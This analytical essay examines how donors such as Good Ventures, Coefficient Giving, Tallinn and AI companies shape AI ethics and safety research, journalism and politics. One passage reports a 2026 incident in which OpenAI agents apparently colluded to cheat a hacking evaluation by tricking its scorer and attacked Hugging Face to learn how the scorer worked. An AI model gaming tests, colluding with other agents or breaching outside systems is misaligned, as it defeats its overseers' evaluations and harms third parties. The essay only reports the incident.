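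There is clearer evidence that Omidyar Network wants policy results. The organization supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. A researcher who studies market power could reasonably expect more interest from the organization than one who works on abstract theory.

Personal ties may also have mattered. Until 2019, Ito sat on the boards of both Knight and MacArthur, according to The Intercept. Knight was a donor to the Initiative, which funded Ito's Media Lab. Such ties could lead funders to favour a familiar institution even if nobody had a view about what it should study.

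If foundations pay only for advocacy, companies may gain more influence over technical research, leaving campaigners to rely on methods that companies helped to choose. Microsoft scientists published one of the founding papers on algorithmic fairness in 2012. Its lead author, Cynthia Dwork, told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. Her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was building an advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. Amazon later co-funded the US government's programme on fairness in AI.

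### Refusing company money

Research groups and conferences have tried to protect themselves by disclosing company money, suspending particular sponsors or refusing gifts. FAccT, the fairness conference, relied first on disclosure. Its organisers published a statement on sponsorship and financial support, while Google sponsored the conference in each of its first three years and Microsoft and Facebook in two of them. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that disclosure only reveals a conflict of interest, and doubted that it prevented unconscious bias. They preferred ending or severely limiting financial ties, which medical ethicists call sequestration. FAccT moved in that direction in 2021, when it suspended Google's sponsorship after the company had parted with both leaders of its AI ethics team.

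Some institutes have reduced their ties more permanently, as Data & Society did with its gift policy. AI Now once received money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, but its recent grants on record come from foundations. DAIR's founding donors included no technology company. EleutherAI refused the venture capitalist's offer but accepted grants from the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI.

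Giving up company money can make a group more dependent on its other donors. Suppose an institute spends $3 million a year, with $1.5 million coming from one foundation and $600,000 from companies. If the institute refuses the company money and the foundation replaces it, the foundation's share rises from 50 to 70 percent. If nobody replaces it, the institute loses four researchers at $150,000 each.

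Refusing grants also doesn't give researchers access to the systems they want to study. In 2021 Facebook shut down a monitoring project at New York University and pressured AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group where Kayser-Bril works, into destroying a tool that tracked how Instagram chose posts for its users. Abdalla and Abdalla suggested laws that would force companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. The EU's Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, so they can study some of these systems without a company's goodwill.

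## How funders shaped the safety agenda

AI safety depends on a single source of money far more than AI ethics does. In 2025, about three-quarters of the money from AI safety's main funders came through Coefficient Giving, mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures. If a donor of that size loses interest in a topic, the others may not be able to replace the money.

Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, $75 million of it from one donor, and every donor spends 4 percent of its budget on a small topic. The topic receives $4 million. If the large donor drops it, the others would have to spend 16 percent of their budgets on the topic to maintain its funding. If the field instead had ten equal donors and one dropped the topic, the other nine could replace the lost money by raising their share from 4 percent to about 4.4 percent.

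Applicants may avoid topics that a large donor might dislike. The donor also has little evidence that could show it is wrong, because nobody can count the extinctions a grant prevented the way a malaria charity can count cases. Campos and Schiff point out that grantmakers therefore rely on indirect signs of success, which are often based on their own views about how AI will develop. A funder who expects a certain danger will tend to count research on that danger as progress.

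### What the technical grants paid for

In October 2024 an analysis on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, sorted Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants by subject, using its public grant database. The grants for that year came to $28 million, and 68 percent, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. The other $9 million went to everything else, including research on how models work internally and on the theory of alignment.

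The percentage is rough because it covers only part of the year and depends on how one person classified the work. A test for deception, for example, could count as an evaluation or as alignment research. Coefficient later reported $46 million for technical safety in 2024. If that figure uses the same definition, the analysis left out $18 million, and the true share for evaluations could be between 41 and 80 percent. Even 41 percent is a very large share for one kind of research.

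Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 analysis, but the largest grants since then have gone to groups known for work other than evaluations, such as Redwood Research (AI control) and Resolution (alignment theory). Resolution's $160 million was more than eight times the total for evaluations in that analysis. Evaluations almost certainly receive a smaller share of the funding now, though they may still receive more money than before.

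A change this fast is hard on researchers. A student who chose a doctoral topic in 2024 based on Open Philanthropy's grants would probably have chosen evaluations, and would still have been a student when the programme made its largest grant yet, which went to theory.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several "sub-causes" and by default would not enter new ones. The cuts came to less than 5 percent of its yearly giving and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. The foundation said it had expanded into more areas than its leaders could follow, and that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. It never published a full list of what it had dropped.

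The best available list for AI safety is in Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024). Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had just helped choose grants for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The categories are his. The last column gives an October 2025 update from *An update from Good Ventures*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum.

| Area that Good Ventures stopped funding | Todd's examples | Position in October 2025 |
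|---|---|---|
| Many Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation | Open to more AI policy work on the right, case by case |
| Problems that remain even if AI is aligned | Digital sentience, regulation of explosive growth | Open to work on digital minds |
| The rationality community | LessWrong, Lightcone, MIRI | Not mentioned |
| Outreach in high schools | Non-Trivial | Not mentioned |

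The rationality community is a network of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worried about AI long before it was popular. Good Ventures also withdrew from some causes outside AI, including the welfare of insects and wild animals.

Moskovitz explained the decision in the forum discussion. He said each cause took up his attention, energy and political influence as well as his money, and that these were scarcer than money. He felt responsible for what grantees did, had disagreed with too many outcomes, and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to stop checking. For example, he had thought for a long time about whether to fund insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, and still wasn't convinced. He wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over.

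Moskovitz's critics thought he was mainly protecting his reputation. He called "PR risk" too narrow a description, though he accepted that the harms included damage to his reputation. One critic replied that people working on AI must be free to follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion, and that a donor who avoids embarrassing topics will discourage them. The critic described people who had become more cautious. Moskovitz answered that, if this account was right, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

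### Who lost money

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference centre in Berkeley, has given the most detailed account of losing funding. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* records $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's work other than LessWrong and new projects. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, writes in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that Good Ventures then ruled out further grants. Lightcone had shrunk from about $8 million a year to $3 million.

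FTX's collapse caused part of that fall. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15 percent on lawyers. Habryka also says that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. He was asking readers for donations at the time, but some of Open Philanthropy's own evidence supports him. In 2020 it asked people whose work it valued what had helped them, and estimated how much each organisation spent per unit of impact. Of the five organisations in the table Habryka reproduces, SPARC, a summer programme for talented students, spent the least at $9, followed by LessWrong at $46 and 80,000 Hours at $88. Todd lists both SPARC and LessWrong among the groups that lost Good Ventures' support.

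The ranking doesn't prove that these were the best grants, because Open Philanthropy chose the survey's respondents and considered other things besides the survey. But it suggests that measured results had little to do with the withdrawal. Moskovitz also indicated this when he wrote that he would rather leave some value unclaimed than be responsible for the rationality community.

Todd estimated that groups in the dropped categories could apply for only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. Many turned to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he thought they had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much benefit per dollar as a typical project to get funded in the 2024 round. The fund gave away about $19 million, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, but could not fill all the gaps. Todd did not publish a calculation and was encouraging other donors to step in, but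 he had seen the applications.

The think tanks may have been the most damaging loss, because Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress five months after the announcement. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team denied that money was the problem, saying the team had looked for promising groups on the right for years, could find other donors for them, and had millions of dollars available but few good applicants. A critic replied that people don't found organisations that they expect the largest donor to reject. Either account would explain the shortage of applicants. Good Ventures has since changed its position, and if many good proposals arrive now, the critic was probably right.

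None of these topics disappeared. Vitalik Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, before the announcement. In 2026 Moskovitz himself helped finance Lightcone Commons, whose grant-making method Lightcone had helped build. Digital minds research received no new Good Ventures money for more than a year.

Nuclear security came closer to losing all its funding. The MacArthur Foundation had withdrawn from the subject, and FTX's Future Fund was going to provide about $10 million a year. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* reports that after FTX failed, Longview Philanthropy's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give in 2023. Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap because it had raised its standards and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity.

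### Whether a second donor widens the agenda

Tallinn's giving is the best test of whether another large donor makes a difference, because his priorities differ from Coefficient's. He has said he prefers to fund efforts to restrict AI, whereas Coefficient's largest categories in 2025 were technical safety, security and training people for the field. People who think alignment is too hard to solve in time will probably find Tallinn's approach more convincing, since better research won't help if companies build dangerous systems first.

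In *aog's Shortform*, a forum writer describes a similar division in the field between two especially influential groups. One includes MIRI, LessWrong, ControlAI and Pause AI, and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Redwood, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests models, and works on practical safety techniques. The writer doesn't connect either group to particular donors, but Good Ventures stopped funding MIRI and LessWrong, while Coefficient made large grants to Redwood. METR fits this pattern less well since, according to Todd, it had not received Open Philanthropy money recently.

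Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supported some groups that Open Philanthropy did not. In the 2024 round, for example, it gave $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.6 million to the center's political arm. It also continued to support Lightcone. The fund helped keep a wider range of organisations running, but it was too small to balance Open Philanthropy. Its $35 million for AI safety in 2025 was less than a tenth of Coefficient's total.

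The two funders also get advice from the same small community. According to Habryka, about half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders have had to sit out decisions on Lightcone because many of them are friends with its staff. The fund's strict recusal rule prevents favouritism, but the number of people it excludes shows how few outsiders judge the applications.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, agreed in the forum discussion that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk". Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building systems that would bring in other donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and wanted more donors too. But another participant argued that a single large funder can block a reckless project that would embarrass the whole field, while a project with ten possible funders needs only one to say yes.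 This participant thought FTX's rapid spending had done that kind of harm.

### The field's own culture

A donor's preferences can also spread through forums, training and prizes. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field produces and passes on its ideas. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that these reinforce one another.

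One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and follows debates on the forums. This path leads to a job at an AI company, where the student builds language models and reads safety papers from the same forums. Forecasts that dangerous AI is close make the work seem urgent, and prizes reward people who contribute to it. By then, the people who advise and employ the student and judge the research may all share the same assumptions.

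Donors paid for several parts of this process, including 80,000 Hours' career advice and the essay prizes from FTX's Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. The prizes gave people a real chance to disagree, but the funders' staff chose the questions, and someone who rejected the whole approach would have had little reason to enter.

Ahmed and colleagues explain how shared beliefs could persist, but they don't measure how often the community rejects a good idea from outside. Other young disciplines also have their own forums and jargon. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts Ahmed and colleagues' concern that a close community relying on trust and reputation could become a monoculture. It proposes that researchers publish their data and other materials, document how they checked their results, and report attempts to break their own methods. Outsiders could then test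 a claim without knowing the person who made it.

Other work from the field suggests that it is less uniform than its critics think. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. Seventeen people are too few to show how common each view is, and experts who disagree about the future can still depend on the same donor. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, found that much safety work has nothing to do with extinction. This is good evidence about the subject as a whole but weaker evidence about the groups that Coefficient and Tallinn support, because many researchers who make software more reliable have never needed money from either funder.

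Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes close ties between funders and researchers. Many live in the same few cities, and some share offices, friends or homes. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. Conferences can take three months or more to publish a paper, which is a long time for people who expect superintelligence within a few years. But work that skips outside review may repeat old mistakes. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to "mechanistic interpretability", the study of a model's internal workings, kept rediscovering known methods.

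Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Open Philanthropy's grants offer only limited support for this explanation. In the 2024 analysis, its grants for all subjects except evaluations, including interpretability, totaled $9 million, so Anthropic's example and researchers' curiosity probably mattered more.

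### Who chooses the grants

In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to look up the careers of the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The director found nobody who had chosen grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. A few had worked for ordinary charities, including one who had spent a decade in a senior fundraising role.

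The director of the Center for AI Policy also counted about four grantmakers with a background in research for each one with a background in political advocacy. The director estimated a similar ratio, three researchers to one advocate, at organisations working on US AI governance. People may be better at judging work that resembles their own, so the grantmakers' backgrounds could help explain why research received more money. But several of these funders had turned the center down, and its director had an obvious reason to look for a bias against advocacy.

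Another, simpler explanation is the especially high bar that Open Philanthropy told the group it set for organisations that lobby. It did so partly because gifts to these organisations receive less favourable tax treatment and few donors support them. A foundation would face the same tax rules even if all its staff came from politics.

The complaint about how funders reach decisions is more persuasive. The director had previously run competitions for homelessness grants, in which a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants knew the rules in advance and saw the scores afterwards. The Long-Term Future Fund also scores applications, from −5 to +5, and funds those with a high enough average, but it has no common list of what earns a point. Open Philanthropy publishes general criteria,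 such as an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, and weighs them "holistically". Applicants who can't tell what a score depends on are more likely to guess at the funder's tastes. One grantmaker objected that detailed targets would encourage groups to hold pointless meetings with congressional staff to raise their scores.

### The funders' defence

The funders mainly defend their early choices by arguing that nobody else could have made them. Campos and Schiff note that when the field began, it had no university courses, qualifications or record of success to judge applicants by. A foundation that funds cancer research can ask hundreds of established scientists to review a proposal. Open Philanthropy could have asked ordinary AI researchers, but most of those Karnofsky interviewed had not thought much about the problem. Funding people its advisers knew and trusted was a reasonable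 way to start.

This defence has weakened as the field has grown. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had regarded alignment as "very fringe", but computer science departments now have plenty of students who want to work on it. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Funders can now find far more qualified reviewers outside their own circle, although few of them have examined the internals of the most advanced models.

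Funders can also point to grants for people who disagree with them. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published a criticism of the field's insularity that named Coefficient's own ties. In a forum discussion, a critic of the 2024 withdrawal agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff were happy to work with people who were highly critical of them. The critic thought this was much less true of Good Ventures, which makes the final decision on most of the money.

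## What funding did to each camp's credibility

A donor's stake in what researchers conclude gives outsiders a good reason to check the research, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong. Suppose someone thinks a new AI model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. A careful evaluator warns about 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, so a warning raises the chance to 90 percent. Another evaluator, whose donor profits from alarm, warns about every model. That evaluator's warning leaves the chance at 50 percent, so it is no evidence that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

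Internal documents can provide evidence of bias if they show a funder asking for a conclusion or a researcher suppressing one. Comparing evaluators' results can also provide it. Suppose an evaluator whose donor owns shares in an AI company passes nine of that company's ten models and five of ten from its rivals. Evaluators without such a donor test the same models and pass six of the company's and five of the rivals'. The first evaluator is more lenient than the others only towards the donor's company, which suggests bias, though ten models is a small sample. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI safety groups.

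### Epstein's gifts to the MIT Media Lab

Jeffrey Epstein, the donor who most embarrassed AI ethics, had no obvious interest in the field's conclusions. The financier pleaded guilty in 2008 to sex offences involving a minor, and federal agents arrested him for sex trafficking in July 2019. The next month, Joi Ito apologised for accepting Epstein's money for the MIT Media Lab, one of the two anchor institutions of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. In September, Ronan Farrow reported in The New Yorker that lab staff had recorded gifts from Epstein as anonymous and hidden the extent of his involvement. Ito resigned the following day.

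Lawyers hired by MIT later found that Epstein had donated $850,000 to the university between 2002 and 2017, including $525,000 for the Media Lab. Ito had also taken $1.2 million from him for private investment funds.

Ethan Zuckerman, who ran the lab's Center for Civic Media, and Rodrigo Ochigame, the graduate researcher who went on to criticise "ethical AI", announced that they would leave the lab over the scandal. Ito also left the boards of Knight and MacArthur, two of the field's main funders. The scandal probably did not cause the lab to lose its grant from the Initiative, because the grant covered only 2017 and 2018.

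Ito's conduct was a reason to doubt the lab's judgement about donors, and it made the lab a poor authority on other people's ethics, but it was not evidence about whether the lab's research was right. Joy Buolamwini was working in Zuckerman's group when she found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. A US government standards agency, with different funding, also found large racial gaps when it tested a different task. In December 2019, three months after Ito resigned, it published tests of 189 facial-recognition algorithms, many of which wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

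### Political attacks on ethics funders

Ford and Open Society came under heavy political attack in 2025, but mostly over subjects other than their AI grants. In August, a senior Justice Department official told federal prosecutors to draw up plans to investigate Open Society. In September, Vice President JD Vance accused both foundations of paying for a magazine article about the murdered activist Charlie Kirk and complained about their tax treatment.

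The Trump administration attacked ideas that ethics researchers had promoted. In July 2025 it issued an executive order against "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models free of ideological bias, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of such an ideology. The administration objected to these ideas regardless of who had funded them. By autumn 2026 the fight over AI donors had moved to AI safety. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Trump's allies had opened "a new front" against Anthropic and safety advocates with ties to effective altruism.

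### FTX and the name of effective altruism

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged AI safety more than Epstein's gifts damaged AI ethics, because he had been one of effective altruism's best-known members as well as a donor. Nearly a year after FTX failed, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* still described effective altruism as a movement the "disgraced FTX founder" had made famous. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith in 2026 that the label "definitely has a lot of baggage", and pointed out that many of his staff came from outside the movement.

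Charlotte Alter reported in Time in March 2023 that several of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before FTX collapsed. His cryptocurrency fraud bears on how well those leaders judge people, though not on whether a future AI system could escape human control. Safety donors ask the public to trust their estimates of dangers that nobody can yet measure, so a serious misjudgement about someone they knew well is a fair reason to want those estimates checked.

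Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

### Safety donors' ties to Anthropic

Several of the people who paid for AI safety research, or chose the grants, also had ties to Anthropic:

| Person or company | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Joined the $124 million funding round of 2021; Moskovitz was a non-voting board observer |
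| Jaan Tallinn | Invested in the same round |
| FTX | Bought $500 million of non-voting shares later |
| Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants | One of four board members in October 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive | Married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei; later joined the company |
| Jason Matheny, head of RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee | Joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board in September 2023 |

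Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND said the same of Matheny and had reviewed his role for conflicts of interest. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold most of its Anthropic shares in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers, according to Fortune (2025).

In 2023 Moskovitz pledged that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article in which a spokesperson declined to name the nonprofit that received his and Tuna's stake in early 2025. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Moskovitz said that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Slowing down would probably lower the share price,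 so his call for it is some evidence that he isn't trying to raise the price, though weaker evidence than if he still owned the shares.

Tallinn also invests in AI and spends the returns on safety. He argues that well-known founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that safety work needs more money if AI advances quickly. But he accepts that an investment can look like an endorsement. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly for that reason, and partly because he thought owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. Tallinn also acknowledges that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money may arrive too late if AI advances very fast.

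Critics of these ties told Politico that Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting licences for advanced AI, which would protect companies such as Anthropic from competition. But in June 2023 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while researchers at RAND and another grantee, the Center for a New American Security, supported it. Anthropic may have privately wanted licensing, but the public record on this issue doesn't fit the claim that the grantees were serving its interests.

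### When AI shares pay for AI scrutiny

Moskovitz's pledge means that he won't profit from Anthropic's success, but the charities that he and Tuna support still may. Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic who posts on X, claims that the couple's Anthropic shares went to Good Ventures and grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months (Bass 2026). He argues from this that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can't be independent of Anthropic because METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did.

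Bass's figures are unverified, and the couple have not said which nonprofit holds the shares. The claim that METR is on Anthropic's "payroll" is wrong even by Bass's account, in which the money passes through a foundation. When Benjamin Todd reviewed the field in 2024, METR had not recently received money from Open Philanthropy.

An evaluator funded by a foundation that owns shares in an AI company has much more reason to worry about displeasing the foundation than about the share price. Suppose the foundation owns $8 billion of the company's shares, gives away 5 percent of their value each year, or $400 million, and grants the evaluator $4 million of that. If the evaluator publishes a damning report and the shares fall by 1 percent, the foundation loses $80 million and its yearly giving falls by $4 million. If every grant shrinks by the same proportion, the evaluator loses $40,000. If the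 report annoys the foundation so much that it ends the grant, the evaluator loses $4 million, a hundred times as much. It would face that larger risk with any large donor.

A crash in AI shares, the danger Stan points to, would affect everyone at once. A group that expects to lose its funding in a crash may find it harder to say that AI companies are overvalued, even if it can easily say that their products are dangerous.

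Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 could be suspected of bias in either direction. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to analyse what its agents had done. Coefficient, whose founders had backed OpenAI's main rival, funds Redwood, so a suspicious reader might expect Redwood to be too hard on OpenAI. But the investigators also needed OpenAI's cooperation, which could have made them too soft. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators took no payment from the company, in line with their own policy, but used about $400,000 of its computing credits.

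Their report covered the agents' activity from 26 June to 13 July and traced the attack to an attempt to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Some of the challenges seemed impossible, so agents shared ways to trick the program that scored their answers, and they appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The investigators did not attribute the attack to a plan to seize power, though that story would have been more frightening and more useful for raising money. OpenAI and Hugging Face have their own records of what happened, so either could dispute the findings.

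### The charge that donors manufactured the alarm

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, blamed Americans' pessimism about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that rich effective altruists had paid for. A month earlier he had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Critics often support the charge with Nirit Weiss-Blatt's tally of donations. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative Stanford Review, Wang (2026) describes a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, through political committees, philanthropies, research groups and advocates.

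The donors paid for publicity and many of their grantees coordinate, as is true of most campaigns, including those against smoking and for lower taxes. To show that the alarm was manufactured, critics would need evidence that donors or grantees didn't believe their own warnings, or that few people would have worried without the money.

The timing suggests that Open Philanthropy's concern about AI risk was sincere. It made the subject a priority in 2016, five years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Berger told Smith that other people thought the subject "really weird" at the time. A funder trying to raise the price of AI shares would have been unlikely to start by paying for research on extinction.

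It is harder to say whether people would have worried anyway. The Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 38 percent in 2022. The share jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and was 50 percent in 2025. The jump came after both the release of ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of that spring, so it fits both Sacks's explanation and the simpler one that people had started using the technology. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction only slightly changed people's views of the danger. Publicity probably caused some of the public's fear, but not most of it.

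Some of the best-known warnings came from people who did not need the donors' money. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. AI Impacts has received safety funding and wrote the questions, so the survey isn't fully independent, and only about 15 percent of the researchers it contacted replied. But most respondents worked in ordinary AI research, where warning of extinction brings no obvious reward.

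The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI, many of which could benefit from the policies he supported. He denied any conflict, and government ethics lawyers had given him waivers. As with the safety donors' money, his investments are a reason to check his claim, but they don't refute it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, seeking information about their funding. They included Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees; the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded a decade earlier; and the San Francisco Foundation, a community funder that had questioned OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company.

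Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was behind groups that had sided with Musk. This was a reasonable question to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. But Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk had not funded the group and that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety law. A list of donors would have answered the question about Musk without those messages, which concerned a state law. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

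The episode shows the harm in treating funding as grounds for an investigation. OpenAI could easily pay for the lawyers, but a group of three people might have to stop its other work to search its files. Critics who expect such a demand may say less, whoever funds them.

### Safety money in newsrooms

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms, promised to spend $10 million on coverage of AI by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the center as close to the AI safety movement. Grant records in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* support this description, listing about $26 million in grants to the center since 2022, with 89 percent from Coefficient and 8 percent from Tallinn.

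*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with the US public broadcaster NPR. NPR was to receive a separate $250,000. If the money comes from Tarbell's donors in the same proportions as its past income, about $427,000 of the podcast's grant comes from Coefficient.

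A grant like this can make even earlier praise look suspect. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) supports its case for Epoch AI, a Coefficient grantee, by citing an award Roose gave the group in The New York Times in 2024. The podcast grant came about two years later, so it doesn't explain the award. But if Roose praises Epoch again, listeners will have to wonder whether the grant influenced him, which hurts Epoch's credibility as well as his.

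Nobody seems to have compared stories by reporters Tarbell supports with their colleagues' coverage of the same events. This would be fairly easy because the stories are public, and it would be a better way than listing donors to test the accusation that Tarbell pays for alarmist coverage.

AI companies also pay for journalism, and on a larger scale. According to Tofel's *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, is wary of OpenAI's growing role but doesn't think newsrooms should vet donors. He argues that a newsroom that bans some donors appears to endorse the others, and that readers may doubt it can report fairly on the ones it has banned.

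### Safety and industry money in elections

Curi reported in mid-October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on US races in the 2026 election cycle. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Guardrails Alliance, a group with support from technology workers, had raised $11.7 million.

Much of this was a response to Leading the Future, a political committee that technology executives and investors launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes candidates who want strict AI rules, and an affiliated group paid for a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national policy. Industry money therefore funded some of the public attacks on safety advocates. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor and effective altruist, told Curi that he started giving because he feared such a rich opponent would frighten politicians into silence.

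Neither side represents the whole industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future but withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anyone who discounts Leading the Future's message because leaders of AI companies paid for it should be equally cautious about Public First Action's.

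Election spending could damage the credibility of safety research even if nobody changes a result. US charities such as Redwood can't support candidates, but their employees can. If an employee who has donated to a candidate later reports that a model is dangerous, an opponent can look up the donation and call the finding partisan. Some Democratic critics of Guardrails Alliance already warn that its attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

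### Disclosure, mixed funding and recusal

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The secrecy of Epstein's gifts made the scandal at MIT much worse, while Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's family ties when it announced its OpenAI grant in 2017, so critics had the facts from the start. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of Congress's ethics office, told Politico there should be "full disclosure" of who pays for fellows in congressional offices. By that standard, the undisclosed name of the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares is an obvious gap, because without it outsiders can't tell which groups depend on the shares.

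Readers may not know how to adjust for a funding source once it is disclosed. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure is more useful to other researchers, who can repeat the work, than to a reader who has to guess how large the bias is.

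Mixed funding reduces the power of any one donor. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its main grantees want only a minority of their money from a single source. If a group accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each $1 million it raises elsewhere lets it take another $1 million from Good Ventures, or about $670,000 if the limit is 40 percent. Coefficient also argues that policy groups are more persuasive when their donors suit their politics or region, such as conservative donors for a conservative think tank. It admits that its own large share of the field's funding leaves blind spots and that it was slow to expand technical safety research.

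More donors don't always mean more independence. Coefficient advises over 20 individuals who give to AI safety, so a group could have five donors who all follow the same advice. Its donors may also own the same shares. Suppose a group receives $1 million a year from each of four donors, and AI shares fall by 80 percent. If all four hold their wealth in AI and cut their giving to match, the group's budget falls to $800,000. If only one does, it falls to $3.2 million. To survive a crash, a safety group needs donors whose wealth isn't tied to AI, which could include the older foundations that support AI ethics.

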